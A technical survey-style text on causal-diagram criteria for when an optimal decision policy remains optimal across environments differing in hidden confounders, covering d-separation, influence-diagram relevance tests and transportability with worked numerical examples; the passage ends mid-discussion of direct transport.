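# When Does an Optimal Policy Stay Optimal? Causal-Diagram Criteria for Environments That Differ in Hidden Confounders

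## Hidden causes, causal diagrams and what it means for the best policy to stay the same

A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's actions based on what the agent observes, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected reward attainable in a given environment. A policy that is optimal in one environment can be mediocre or harmful in another. Sometimes the reason is obvious, such as a new goal or a new set of actions. The harder cases involve hidden variables, such as a patient's genes, the true state of a machine with a noisy gauge, or something an earlier decision-maker knew but did not record. If a hidden variable influences both the agent's observations and its reward, and two environments differ in how that variable is distributed or how it affects what the agent observes, the same observation may mean something different in each environment.

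*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented but realistic case in which a model that predicts sepsis works well at the hospital that built it and badly at another. Analysts reweight the data to match the new mix of patients, but accuracy barely improves because the hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The right fix is to calibrate the monitors. Analysts could not learn this from the data alone, because quite different causes can produce the same statistical pattern.

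Their example concerns prediction. The question for decisions is slightly different and in one way easier, because the best action can stay the same even when the rewards change considerably. Can we tell in advance whether it will, if we know which variables influence which but not the probabilities?

### Structural causal models and their diagrams

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, take over the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition of a structural causal model, which has four parts:

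- a set of hidden variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- a set of observed variables;
- for each observed variable a function, its mechanism, which computes its value from other observed variables and from some of the hidden ones;
- a probability distribution over the hidden variables.

The model generates one case by drawing the hidden values and then evaluating the mechanisms in causal order. The mechanisms are deterministic, so all the randomness in the model comes from the hidden variables. Which variables are hidden depends on the agent. For example, a doctor who has a patient's DNA results faces a different decision problem from a doctor who doesn't, even though the biology is the same.

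*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives a full worked example of the definition, set in a small clinic. The hidden variable U is a patient's age, rescaled to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Doctors know the age and give treatment X = 1 to everyone with U below 0.8 and treatment X = 0 to the rest. A patient recovers if U is below 0.4 − ηX, where η is between 0 and 0.4. If η = 0.1, the clinic's records show that nobody on treatment 0 recovers and 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do, so treatment 1 looks far better. But 40% of patients would recover if everyone got treatment 0, and only 30% would if everyone got treatment 1. The records are misleading because doctors gave treatment 0 only to patients too old to recover on either treatment.

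The causal diagram of such a model has a node for each observed variable and an arrow from V to W if V is an input to W's mechanism. A two-headed arrow joins V and W if their mechanisms share a hidden input or have correlated hidden inputs. The clinic's diagram has an arrow X → Y, where Y is recovery, and a two-headed arrow X ↔ Y for age. Age is an unobserved confounder here, meaning a hidden variable that influences two or more of the others. A confounder can also be drawn as its own node U, with arrows U → X and U → Y. This section often uses that form because it makes the paths easier to follow.

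The diagram leaves out everything numerical. An arrow means that one variable may influence another, and Park and Lee point out that the real assumptions lie in the missing arrows, each of which rules out an influence. Bareinboim and colleagues change the recovery rule from 0.4 − ηX to 0.4 + ηX, which leaves the diagram unchanged but makes treatment 1 the better one. So we can't determine the best treatment from a diagram alone, but we can sometimes establish that whichever treatment is best in one environment is also best in another.

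### Reading independence off a diagram

The tool for this is d-separation, which tests whether information can pass between two variables once an observer knows the values of certain others. It checks each path between the two variables. A path can follow each arrow in either direction but cannot visit a node twice. The arrows at a node in the middle of a path can be arranged in three ways.

A chain has the form A → B → C. Rain wets the road and a wet road lengthens braking distance, so rain and braking distance are correlated. But if you already know how wet the road is, learning that it rained doesn't help you predict braking distance, which is what it means for knowledge of the middle node to block the chain.

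In a fork, B ← A → C, the middle node is a common cause. Suppose older immigrants speak the local language less well and also respond less well to a drug. Language skill then predicts the drug's success, though neither affects the other. Once age is known, language skill no longer helps with the prediction, so knowing the middle node blocks a fork too.

A collider, A → B ← C, works the opposite way. It blocks its path while its value is unknown, and learning its value, or the value of anything it influences, opens the path. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) illustrates this with two independent coins. Neither coin carries information about the other until a witness reports that at least one of them landed tails. The chance that the first coin shows tails then rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and to 1 if the second turns out to be heads.

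A set Z of known variables d-separates X and Y if it blocks every path between them. X and Y are then independent given Z in every model with that diagram, whatever the model's parameters. If Z fails to d-separate them, then by Park and Lee's statement of the theorem, X and Y are dependent given Z in at least one such model, but not necessarily in all of them. The theorem doesn't establish whether the dependence is large enough to alter a decision.

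### A policy replaces a mechanism

A policy consists of one decision rule for each action, and each rule gives the probabilities of the possible choices for every value of the inputs the agent observes. Deploying a policy is an intervention in the model. Bareinboim and colleagues define it as replacing the mechanism that produced the action with the decision rule, while leaving every other mechanism and the distribution of the hidden variables unchanged. In the diagram, this removes all arrows into the action, including two-headed ones, and adds arrows from the chosen inputs to the action. The inputs must not be effects of the action.

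When there is a single action A with inputs S and reward Y, the expected reward under a rule π is

Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s) · Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a | s) · E[Y | s, do(a)],

where do(a) marks that the agent sets the action, as opposed to merely noticing that someone took it. The inputs come before the action, so the rule has no influence on the weights P(s). One can therefore optimise each input value separately: for each s, find the actions with the highest E[Y | s, do(a)] and choose among them. With several actions in a row the argument needs more care, because early actions help to determine what the agent observes later.

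### What has to stay the same

Let B(s) be the set of best actions at input s. Suppose a policy comes from a source environment and will be used in a target environment. Optimal-policy invariance holds between the two environments if B(s) is the same in both for every input s that can occur in both. Equivalently, the two environments have the same set of best decision rules on their shared inputs.

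The definition compares sets of optimal policies because several policies can tie for best. Suppose two drugs do equally well in the source environment, but one does better in the target. The environments then share an optimal policy, but a learner in the source may settle on the other drug, and a hospital that imported that choice would get worse results. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) also refer to the set of optimal policies for this reason in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They build on a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues, who showed that potential shaping, a particular way of adding bonuses to a reward function, always preserves the whole set. One-way transfer requires only that every action that is best in the source is also best in the target. Graphical criteria usually establish that the two sets are equal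 anyway, because they work by showing that the expected rewards are the same in both environments.

Unreachable inputs cause the opposite problem. An input with P(s) = 0 contributes nothing to the sum above, so every action is "optimal" there. If we compared whole policies, two environments could appear to disagree only because one of them allows any action at an input that never arises in it. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025), which studies training agents on simplified versions of a task, therefore states its guarantee only for inputs that can occur in both tasks when the agent acts optimally in each. The guarantee is worded as though each task had a single optimal policy, but reading it as a statement about sets accounts for ties.

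Because this definition of invariance covers only shared inputs, it places no requirement on how a policy handles an input that is common in the target but never occurs in the source. A policy trained where an alarm never sounds may satisfy the definition and still have no sensible response when the alarm sounds.

### Marking where two environments differ

To reason about two environments in one diagram, researchers add a selection node for each suspected difference. In Pearl and Bareinboim's version, the node points at a variable whenever that variable's mechanism, or the distribution of its hidden inputs, might differ between the two. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) stresses that these nodes are not ordinary random variables. Each is more like a switch with one position per environment, and Butler and colleagues, who draw the nodes as squares, likewise put no probability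 distribution over the positions. Li and colleagues call these nodes edit indicators. Leaving out a selection node, like leaving out an ordinary arrow, is an assumption, in this case that the variable's mechanism is identical in both environments. Putting a node on every variable is always safe but useless, because the analyst then cannot rely on anything being the same in both environments.

If a hidden variable appears only as a two-headed arrow between C and Y, it is one of the hidden inputs to both, so a change in its distribution requires a selection node pointing at C and at Y. If the diagram shows the hidden variable as its own node U, a single selection node pointing at U is enough.

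Environments that involve a hidden confounder can differ in three ways that matter here, and the consequences for the best policy are not alike.

**The hidden variable's distribution changes.** For example, one hospital sees more severe disease than another, or one city has an older population. Butler and colleagues call this a confounder shift when the hidden variable influences both the inputs and the outcome. The relation between inputs and outcome then changes even if every mechanism stays the same. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) describes a related category, prevalence shift, in which datasets differ in how common the condition is.

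**The link from the hidden variable to its proxy changes.** A proxy is an observed stand-in for a hidden variable, as a scan is for a tumour or a questionnaire is for body weight. The medical-imaging paper classes changes of scanner, resolution or protocol as acquisition shift, and Butler and colleagues mention models trained on clinically measured body mass index and then applied to self-reported figures. In a game built by Li and colleagues, a hidden variable determines both the colour of a box and whether pushing it to its goal is rewarded. If a designer paints every box the same colour, the rewards stay the same but the agent loses its only clue to them.

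Observed data often cannot show whether the distribution of a hidden variable has changed or its link to a proxy has. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York. Researchers recorded language skill but not age, and skill levels differ between the cities. New Yorkers may be older, or they may be the same age and acquire the language earlier. If the ages match, the average effect of the treatment carries over unchanged, because language skill does not affect recovery. If New Yorkers are older, the average may need correction. A decision rule that uses language skill may stop being optimal in either case, because the best decision depends on the probable age of a person with a given skill, which depends on both the age distribution and the link between age and skill.

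**The link from the hidden variable to the earlier decision-maker's actions changes.** For example, doctors in one clinic may favour young patients for a treatment while doctors elsewhere do not. If this is the only difference, the optimal policy stays the same. The earlier doctors' habits are the mechanism of the action variable, and a new policy replaces that mechanism, so the two environments become the same model once the policy is in place.

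The habits do matter to anyone who learns from the records. Imagine a second clinic with the same patients and the same biology as Park and Lee's, where doctors pick the treatment by tossing a coin. Its records show recovery rates of 40% on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1, which rank the treatments correctly. The first clinic's records show 0% and 37.5%. Treatment 0 is best in both clinics, but an analyst who simply compared recovery rates would choose it only in the second. The two problems can also occur together. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, study expert records in which the unrecorded variables have a different distribution from the one the learner will face. They prove possibility and impossibility results for imitating the expert under arbitrary shifts of this kind. When the learner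 also receives rewards, they give a sampling procedure that converges to an optimal solution.

The condition "if it is the only one" matters in real hospitals because admission and referral practices determine which patients arrive. Butler and colleagues note that hospital patients tend to be sicker than those in general practice because someone has already filtered them. A difference in practice that affects which patients arrive is therefore a difference in the hidden distribution. If the new policy uses an old doctor's recommendation as an input, that recommendation is now a proxy, and a change in the doctor's habits changes a proxy link.

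### A sensor, a hidden state and two numbers

A model with two parameters illustrates these ideas. A hidden state U is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A sensor reading C equals U with probability q, whatever the value of U. The agent sees C and chooses A, which is 0 or 1. The reward Y is 1 if A = U and 0 otherwise.

There are only four deterministic policies. Following the sensor (A = C) earns 1 whenever the sensor is right, so its expected reward is q. The expected reward is 1 − q for reversing the sensor, p for always choosing 1, and 1 − p for always choosing 0. The best of these four policies is the one with the largest expected reward, and randomising cannot beat it. Following the sensor is therefore optimal exactly when q is at least as large as p, 1 − p and 1 − q. When q = 0.9, it is optimal for any p from 0.1 to 0.9.

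Considering each input separately gives the same answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that U is 1 is pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)) after a reading of 1, and p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q) after a reading of 0. The agent should choose 1 when this probability exceeds one half.

| p | q | P(U = 1) after reading 0 | P(U = 1) after reading 1 | Best policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
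| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.69 | follow the sensor | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | follow the sensor | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.97 | follow the sensor | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.99 | follow the sensor, or always 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.99 | always 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | reverse the sensor | 0.90 |

A reading of 0 leaves a 3% chance that U is 1 when p = 0.2, and a 31% chance when p = 0.8. The best action is the same in both cases because both chances are below one half. At p = 0.95 the chance is above one half, because state 1 is so common that a reading of 0 is more likely to be wrong than right. The agent then does best to ignore the sensor.

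The row with p = 0.9 shows why the definition has to account for ties. Following the sensor is still optimal there, but so is always choosing 1, and an agent that learned to always choose 1 would earn only 0.5 after a move to p = 0.5. Invariance with the case p = 0.5 therefore holds for p strictly between 0.1 and 0.9 and fails at both endpoints. If the sensor is perfect (q = 1) and U is always 1, a reading of 0 is unreachable, so every response to it is equally good. The only reading this environment shares with the case p = 0.5, q = 1 is 1, and the optimal response to it is the same in both.

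A damaged link lowers reward far more than a shifted state in this model. Suppose an agent follows the sensor because it trained at p = 0.5 and q = 0.9. If p rises to 0.95, it gives up 0.05 of expected reward. If q falls to 0.1 instead, it earns 0.1 when it could have earned 0.9. The agent could not detect that fall from the sensor readings, because with p = 0.5 the sensor shows 1 half the time whatever q is. It also cannot always tell from the readings whether to follow the sensor. If the sensor shows 1 in 86% of cases, that is consistent with p = 0.95 and q = 0.9, where the agent should ignore it, and with p = 0.86 and a perfect sensor, where the agent should follow it.

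To see how past behavior affects the log, suppose that a human operator used to make the choice, saw U directly and always matched it. Every action in this operator's log has a reward of 1 at every reading, so the log gives no reason to prefer one action over the other. If the operator had tossed a coin instead, then at p = 0.5 and q = 0.9 the average logged reward would be 0.9 for agreeing with the sensor and 0.1 for disagreeing. The best policy is to follow the sensor, whichever operator came before.

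### The graph test on the same example

With the agent's policy in place, the diagram has the arrows U → C, U → Y, C → A and A → Y. The test adds a selection node and checks whether C and A, which the agent knows once it has acted, d-separate that node from the reward. If they do, E[Y | c, do(a)] is the same in both environments for every shared reading c and every action a, so the same actions are best in both. This test underlies the S-admissible sets of transportability theory and the editable sets that Li and colleagues define for sequences of decisions.

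For a change in p, the selection node S points to U. The path S → U → Y is open because the agent does not observe U. For a change in q, S points to C. The sensor C is a collider on the path S → C ← U → Y, and the agent opens this path by reading it. The test therefore fails in both cases. For a change in the operator's habits, S would point to A, but the policy has already removed the old mechanism for choosing A, along with any difference in it. S therefore has no arrow into the diagram, and the test succeeds. In the diagram of the operator's log, the arrow U → A is still present and knowing A opens the path S → A ← U → Y, so the same test also identifies the problem with learning from records.

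So the diagram is not enough to establish invariance between p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, although the table shows that it holds. The pair p = 0.5 and p = 0.95 has the same diagram and selection node, but the best policy changes. A criterion based only on the diagram must give both pairs the same answer, and "invariant" would be wrong for the second. The same problem arises with a selection node on C, where the best policy changes between q = 0.9 and q = 0.1.

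Approval in such cases requires information that a diagram leaves out, such as a bound on how much the environments can vary. *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) makes the general point that an input that shares a hidden cause with the reward can be worth using in every environment if the environments don't change the system too much. If p stays between 0.2 and 0.8 and q stays at 0.9, following the sensor always earns 0.9, and a policy that ignores the sensor never earns more than 0.8.

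Another kind of knowledge is how the reward is put together. For example, the reward may include an added bonus W that depends on the environment but not on the action. A selection node S on W stays connected to the reward through S → W → Y, so the test fails, but the bonus changes every action's reward by the same amount and therefore never changes which action is best. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (2023) builds on this by splitting the causes of the reward into those that affect which action is best and those that don't. The split requires the reward to be the sum of a part that affects this choice and a part that doesn't. The diagram doesn't show whether it is, because the arrow W → Y would look the same if W multiplied the effect of the action.

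A better measurement can make a failed test succeed. If the agent observes U directly as well as C, knowing U blocks S → U → Y and also S → C ← U → Y, where U is a fork. The test then succeeds for changes in both p and q. This result is correct, because the best action is to match U whatever the values of p and q.

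## Influence diagrams: which parts of a model a decision rule depends on, 2001 to 2003 and after

The graph test in the sensor example was first developed to answer a different question. When there are several decisions to make, the best rule for one may depend on the rule used for another. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, asked when this happens and found that the answer can largely be read from the diagram. Their test was about other decisions, but it works just as well for the mechanism of a hidden variable, and can then show that a change of environment does not change the best decision rule.

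### Chance, decision and utility nodes

An influence diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for variables that no agent controls, decision nodes for an agent's choices, and utility nodes for rewards, which the agent adds together. Arrows into chance and utility nodes work as they do in a causal diagram. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value at the arrow's tail when it chooses. A hidden variable is therefore a chance node with no arrow into the decision. Influence diagrams have no two-headed arrows, so an unobserved confounder needs its own node.

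The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced influence diagrams in the early 1980s for a single decision-maker. Bareinboim and colleagues note that planners use them when they already know the environment's probabilities. The test below, however, needs only the graph. Koller and Milch extended the diagrams to several agents, each with its own utility nodes.

In their main example, Alice wants to build a patio, which would be worth more with an ocean view, but her neighbour Bob's tree blocks the view. She considers poisoning the tree. Bob cannot tell whether she has, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor, who makes it less likely to die over the winter. Alice then decides whether to build, knowing whether a doctor came but without seeing how healthy the tree is.

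### The test, step by step

Call the decision of interest D and the other decision D′. D relies on D′ if a change in the rule at D′ can turn a best rule for D into one that is no longer best. The test for this, which Koller and Milch call s-reachability, has three steps:

1. Find the utility nodes downstream of D that belong to the agent making that decision.
2. Give D′ a new parent, a dummy node with no other connections.
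3. Treat D and all its inputs as known, and look for an open path from the dummy to any of those utility nodes.

If there is an open path, D′ is s-reachable from D.

The reason this works is that an agent who sees inputs s should choose the action d that maximises

Σ<sub>U</sub> E[U | s, d],

where the sum runs over the utility nodes downstream of D. The agent can ignore the rest because its choice has no effect on them. The dummy's values stand for the possible rules at D′. If the dummy is d-separated from the downstream utilities, changing the rule at D′ leaves every term of the sum as it was, and the same actions come out best.

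Separate utility nodes also prevent the needless failure that the added bonus caused in the earlier test. An analyst who knows that the bonus is additive can give it its own utility node, which the test ignores because the node is not downstream of the action.

Alice's best rule for building the patio depends on Bob's rule for calling the doctor, even though she already knows whether the doctor came. There is a path from the dummy to her view: dummy → doctor ← sick tree → dead tree → view. The doctor's visit is a collider on this path, so knowing about the visit opens the path. Alice can infer from a visit that the tree is in trouble if Bob calls a doctor only when the tree looks sick, but she learns nothing about how sick the tree was if he calls one every autumn.

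Bob's best rule does not depend on Alice's rule for poisoning the tree, because he sees whether the tree is sick, and how it got sick makes no difference to what he should do next. In the diagram, his observation blocks the path dummy → poison → sick tree → dead tree.

### What a positive result establishes

Koller and Milch prove that the test is sound and complete. Soundness means that if there is no open path, D does not rely on D′ in any model with that graph, whatever the probabilities and utilities. Completeness means that if there is an open path, at least one choice of probabilities and utilities for the same graph makes D rely on D′, though other choices may not. No test based on the graph alone can be more precise, because every dependence that this one flags occurs in some model with that graph.

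*Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) includes an example in which "possible" and "actual" differ greatly. A breeder keeps a pig for four months and then sells it, for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it is ill. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig for a disease and can inject a drug for 100 kroner. The breeder keeps no records, so each decision depends only on that month's test result.

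Lauritzen and Nilsson found that one rule for the third month, treating the pig if and only if it tests positive for disease, is best alongside every combination of deterministic rules for the first two months. By the graphical test, however, the best third-month rule could depend on the second-month rule, because the path from the second injection to the price is open. The injection affects the pig's later health, which affects the price, and the breeder never sees the pig's true health.

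A third-month injection lowers an ill pig's chance of being ill at the sale from 90% to 50%, which is worth 280 kroner. For a healthy pig the chance falls from 20% to 10%, which is worth 70 kroner. The injection costs 100 kroner, so it pays if the pig's chance of being ill is above 1/7. The vet's test is positive for 80% of ill pigs and negative for 90% of healthy ones. Treating a pig that tests positive is therefore worthwhile if more than about 2% of pigs are ill in the third month, and leaving a pig that tests negative untreated is best if fewer than about 43% are. The earlier decisions can only move that share between 16% and 39%, so they never change the best rule.

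Under the 2001 definition of reliance, D relies on D′ if some rule for D is best against one rule at D′ but not against another. Taken literally, this covers a player who sees every move the opponent makes and has a foolish reply ready for a move the opponent never plays, because that reply does no harm until the opponent's rule changes. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds a clause to the definition so that choices at inputs of probability zero don't count. This brings the definition into line with optimal-policy invariance, which also ignores inputs that cannot occur in both environments.

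### Reading off the order of optimisation

A relevance graph has one node per decision and an arrow wherever one decision relies on another. In the 2001 paper, the arrow runs from D to D′ when D relies on D′. Hammond and colleagues draw it from D′ to D, so it helps to check which convention a graph uses before reading it.

In the tree example, Alice's patio decision relies on Bob's doctor decision, as the collider path showed, but his doesn't rely on hers, because the patio affects nothing he cares about. The graph therefore has a single arrow between these two decisions, patio → doctor, so one finds Bob's best rule first, then treats his decision as a chance node with known probabilities and finds Alice's best rule for the patio. Her poisoning decision relies on both of the others, so it comes last. The resulting order of doctor, patio, poisoning differs from both the order of events and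 its reverse.

Sometimes no such order exists. Koller and Milch describe a card game in which the first player looks at a card and decides whether to bet. The second player sees only the bet and then decides whether to bet too. Both payoffs depend on the card and the two bets. What the first bet reveals about the card depends on the first player's rule, so the second player relies on the first. The first player also relies on the second, whose response affects both payoffs. Because each rule depends on the other, the players' best rules have to be calculated together. If the second player could also see the card, the path through the card would close, and one could optimise the second player's rule first and then the first player's.

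For larger problems, Koller and Milch group decisions whose dependencies form cycles and solve one group at a time. They tested this on a problem in which landowners along a new road choose what to build. With only four landowners, the standard method needs a table of about 4.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> entries. Their method solved the problem for 34 landowners in about an hour and twenty minutes. Koller and Milch (2003) published a longer journal version under the same title.

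Lauritzen and Nilsson developed a similar idea for a single agent, or a team with one shared goal, whose memory is limited. They call a decision extremal if it and its inputs d-separate all the other decisions and their inputs from the utilities downstream of it. An extremal decision has a rule that is best whatever rules the other decisions follow. They find that rule, turn the decision into a chance node that follows it, and look for the next extremal decision. If they can repeat this until no decisions are left, the problem is soluble and the resulting policy is the best one overall.

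While optimising an extremal decision, the analyst must let the other decisions be random, with every option possible. If they follow fixed rules, some inputs to the extremal decision may never occur, and any response to them will count as optimal in the calculation. Lauritzen and Nilsson point out that an earlier paper on the subject went wrong for this reason.

Every problem in which a single agent remembers all its past observations and actions is soluble, but the forgetful pig breeder's problem is not. For such cases Lauritzen and Nilsson improve one rule at a time until no single change helps. This can end at a policy that could be improved only by changing several rules at once. On the pig farm it gave an expected income of 727 kroner. To see how much better a forgetful breeder could do, they gave the breeder extra information, including the pig's true health in the previous month.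 This made the problem soluble, with a best value of 732, so 727 could be at most 5 kroner short. Checking all the deterministic policies showed that 727 was the best a forgetful breeder could do. A breeder with perfect records would have an expected income of 729.

### From other decisions to hidden variables

Once an agent has settled on a rule for D′, that decision behaves like a chance node whose probabilities come from the rule. The 2001 test does not require D′ to be a decision. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, observe that the test's completeness proof does not rely on D′ being a decision either, and they extend the test to every node in the diagram. Hammond and colleagues make the same extension. Both groups add a node for each variable's mechanism, meaning the probabilities of a chance variable or the rule of a decision. An arrow from a mechanism node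 to a decision's rule shows that the mechanism is relevant to the rule.

This is already an invariance test. Suppose that the source and target differ only in the mechanism of a hidden variable V, and that all other decision rules are the same in both. A dummy parent of V, whose values represent all the mechanisms V could have, including those of the source and target, then serves as a selection node. If no path from this parent to the utilities downstream of D is open given D and its inputs, the same actions are best in both environments at every shared input.

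The argument requires the arrows to represent causes. Hammond and colleagues note that arrows between chance nodes in an ordinary influence diagram need not do so. If one of them runs from effect to cause, a single change in the world may alter several nodes' probabilities, and one dummy parent cannot represent that change.

On the pig farm, the hidden variable is the pig's health. Suppose a second farm buys from a worse supplier, and 30% of its pigs are ill in the first month instead of 10%. The path from first-month health to the sale price is open, so the graph does not guarantee that the best third-month rule stays the same. Whether it does depends on the earlier treatments. If the breeder never treats in the first two months, 49% of pigs are ill by the third, which is above the 43% limit, and the best rule is to treat whatever the test shows. If the breeder always treats in the first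 two months, only 19% are ill, and the old rule is still best. If the breeder could see the pig's true health in the third month, the path would close, and treatment would be worth its cost for ill pigs but not for healthy ones, however common the disease had been.

Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, prove that an agent can always do without an input if the decision and the remaining inputs d-separate it from the downstream utilities. The mechanism of such an input can change without affecting the best rule. The converse is false, because an essential input may also have a mechanism that can change without affecting the best rule. For example, the breeder would need to know the pig's true health in the third month, but not how the pig became ill. With the vet's test result, the breeder would also need to know how reliable the test is, because the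 result is useful only as a sign of something hidden.

Relevance concerns the rule an agent would choose if it knew about the change, not what an already trained policy will do. Kenton and colleagues imagine a mouse on ice that can try to go left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right succeeds in 70% of cases. If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, going right succeeds in 30% of cases, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. A policy that stopped learning before the change keeps going right. Some changes don't affect the best choice, and going right would still be better if the cheese were there 60% of the time.

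### When one rule changes another

The test holds all other decision rules fixed. But if an agent re-optimises after the environment changes, those rules may change too, so a mechanism that does not directly affect one decision can still affect it through another.

Kenton and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning. In an actor-critic system, the critic estimates the reward of each possible action, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. The action influences a state of the world, which determines the actual reward. If the state starts to respond differently to actions, the critic's best estimates change, but given the critic's rule, the actor's best rule is still to pick the action with the highest estimate. Once the critic has adapted, however, the actor may have to respond differently to its inputs. The diagram of mechanisms has an arrow from the state's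 mechanism to the critic's rule and another from the critic's rule to the actor's rule, but none directly from the state's mechanism to the actor's rule.

In the job-market example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm that sees only the worker's education decides whether to hire. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. It should therefore hire when the chance that the applicant is hard-working exceeds 1/3.

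Suppose the share of hard-working people falls from 50% to 20%. Workers know their own temperament, so the share is not directly relevant to their choice. It is relevant to the firm, which cannot see temperament. At 50%, one stable outcome is that everyone goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. At 20%, if everyone still went, the firm would do best to hire nobody, and university would then be a waste of money. The share therefore affects the workers' best rule indirectly, by changing the firm's.

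This can also happen within a team that shares one goal. Each day either the north road or the south road is icy, and nobody knows which. A dispatcher leaves a spare battery beside one road without telling the driver where, and the driver then picks a road. The team earns 10 if the driver avoids the ice, and another 1 if the battery is on the road the driver takes. With the driver's rule held fixed, the ice doesn't affect where the battery should go, and the test correctly finds no open path. But if the north road goes from being icy 20% of the time to 80%, the driver should switch to the south road, and the dispatcher should move the battery there too.

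To catch such cases, an analyst has to follow the chains in the relevance graph. For each decision of interest, the analyst collects every decision it relies on, directly or through other decisions, and tests the changed mechanism against each of them. If every test is negative and the problem is soluble, the best rules stay the same, because the first rule in the solving order cannot change, which leaves the problem for the second unchanged, and so on through the order. When rules are equally good, however, an agent might switch between them for no reason and so change what is best elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues exclude this by assuming that agents choose well at every input and always break ties in the same way.

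A single agent with perfect memory does not need the extra tests. At each later decision it knows everything it knew earlier, so its later rules never rely on its earlier ones. A mechanism that matters to a later decision must affect either the later rewards or the information the agent will then act on. In both cases, an open path connects the mechanism to rewards downstream of the earlier decision, so the test on that decision detects it. Indirect relevance needs a separate test when agents forget, when team members cannot share what they know, or when agents have different goals.

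Chains can also pass through mechanisms that are not decision rules. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, not for actual clicks. The diagram has no path from the user's opinions after seeing the recommended content to that reward, so it does not show how a change in people's reactions to content could affect the best policy. If engineers built the click predictor from past users' behaviour, people who react differently will produce a different predictor, and a different policy will then be best. An analyst comparing two such populations has to mark the reward's mechanism as changed too, even though nobody altered it deliberately.

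## Transportability theory, 2011 to 2020: carrying causal effects, and best actions, across environments

Relevance tests on influence diagrams can show that a changed mechanism does not change the best rule, but not what an action will achieve after the change. In *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) asked when experiments in a source environment, together with observations in a target environment, determine the effect of an action in the target. They had in mind researchers who can experiment in one environment but only observe in another, and mention a robot that trains in a simulator and then has to work where experiments are costly. Their answer also yields an invariance test for policies, although policies were not their main concern.

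### Selection diagrams

From here on, P stands for probabilities in the source environment and P′ for probabilities in the target. A selection diagram is the shared causal diagram together with its selection nodes S. Moving from source to target means turning the switch S, so for any variable V

P′(v | do(a)) = P(v | do(a), S = target).

This turns a comparison between two models into a question about independence within one model, which d-separation can answer.

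The two environments don't need the same arrows. If X influences Y only in the source, the analyst keeps the arrow X → Y and points S at Y, and S switches the influence off in the target. But if X causes Y in one environment and Y causes X in the other, the combined graph may contain a cycle, and Pearl and Bareinboim left such cases aside in 2014. The standard setting also assumes that both environments have the same variables, as *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) notes.

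Selection nodes represent differences between populations, not how a sample was drawn. If a trial attracts unusually healthy volunteers, health influences who gets into the data, so the arrow runs from health to selection. This is selection bias, which Pearl and Bareinboim treat separately.

### Why a shared hidden cause needs several marks

Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, describe patients in Houston and Boston who differ in a hidden factor U, such as diet or exercise. U affects blood pressure and also determines who takes an anti-diabetic drug. Suppose that a blood-pressure drug works for people with U = 0 and backfires for people with U = 1, whose blood pressure is under control only without it. In Houston 40% of people have U = 1, so giving everyone the drug controls blood pressure in 60% of them, and giving it to nobody does so in 40%. In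 Boston 70% have U = 1, the two figures are 30% and 70%, and the better choice is the opposite one. (Park and Lee attach figures like these to a later outcome, heart disease. The function they print for that outcome doesn't produce them, but their function for blood pressure does.)

In the causal diagram, U appears as a two-headed arrow between blood pressure and the anti-diabetic drug. An analyst who notices that more people take the anti-diabetic drug in Boston might add a selection node S pointing only to that drug. The path from S to blood pressure would then be S → anti-diabetic drug ↔ blood pressure, which is blocked because the anti-diabetic drug is a collider. The analyst would conclude that the blood-pressure drug has the same effect in both cities, even though the best choice has reversed.

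If only blood pressure were marked, no open path would connect S to the anti-diabetic drug. The analyst would then conclude that the same share of people take the drug in both cities, when the shares are 40% and 70%. Park and Lee's selection diagram therefore has marks on both blood pressure and the drug.

### Direct transport

A set Z of observed variables is S-admissible for the effect of an action A on an outcome Y if Z and A together d-separate S from Y in the selection diagram, after the analyst has removed every arrow into A. When Z is S-admissible,

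The effect of an action a on an outcome y, given covariates z, is the same in the source and target environments if y is independent of the environment indicator S given z under do(a). If P′ denotes the target distribution and P without S denotes the source distribution, then P′(y | do(a), z) = P(y | do(a), z, S = target) = P(y | do(a), z, S = source) = P(y | do(a), z). The first and last equalities follow from the definition of S, and the middle one follows from the independence condition.

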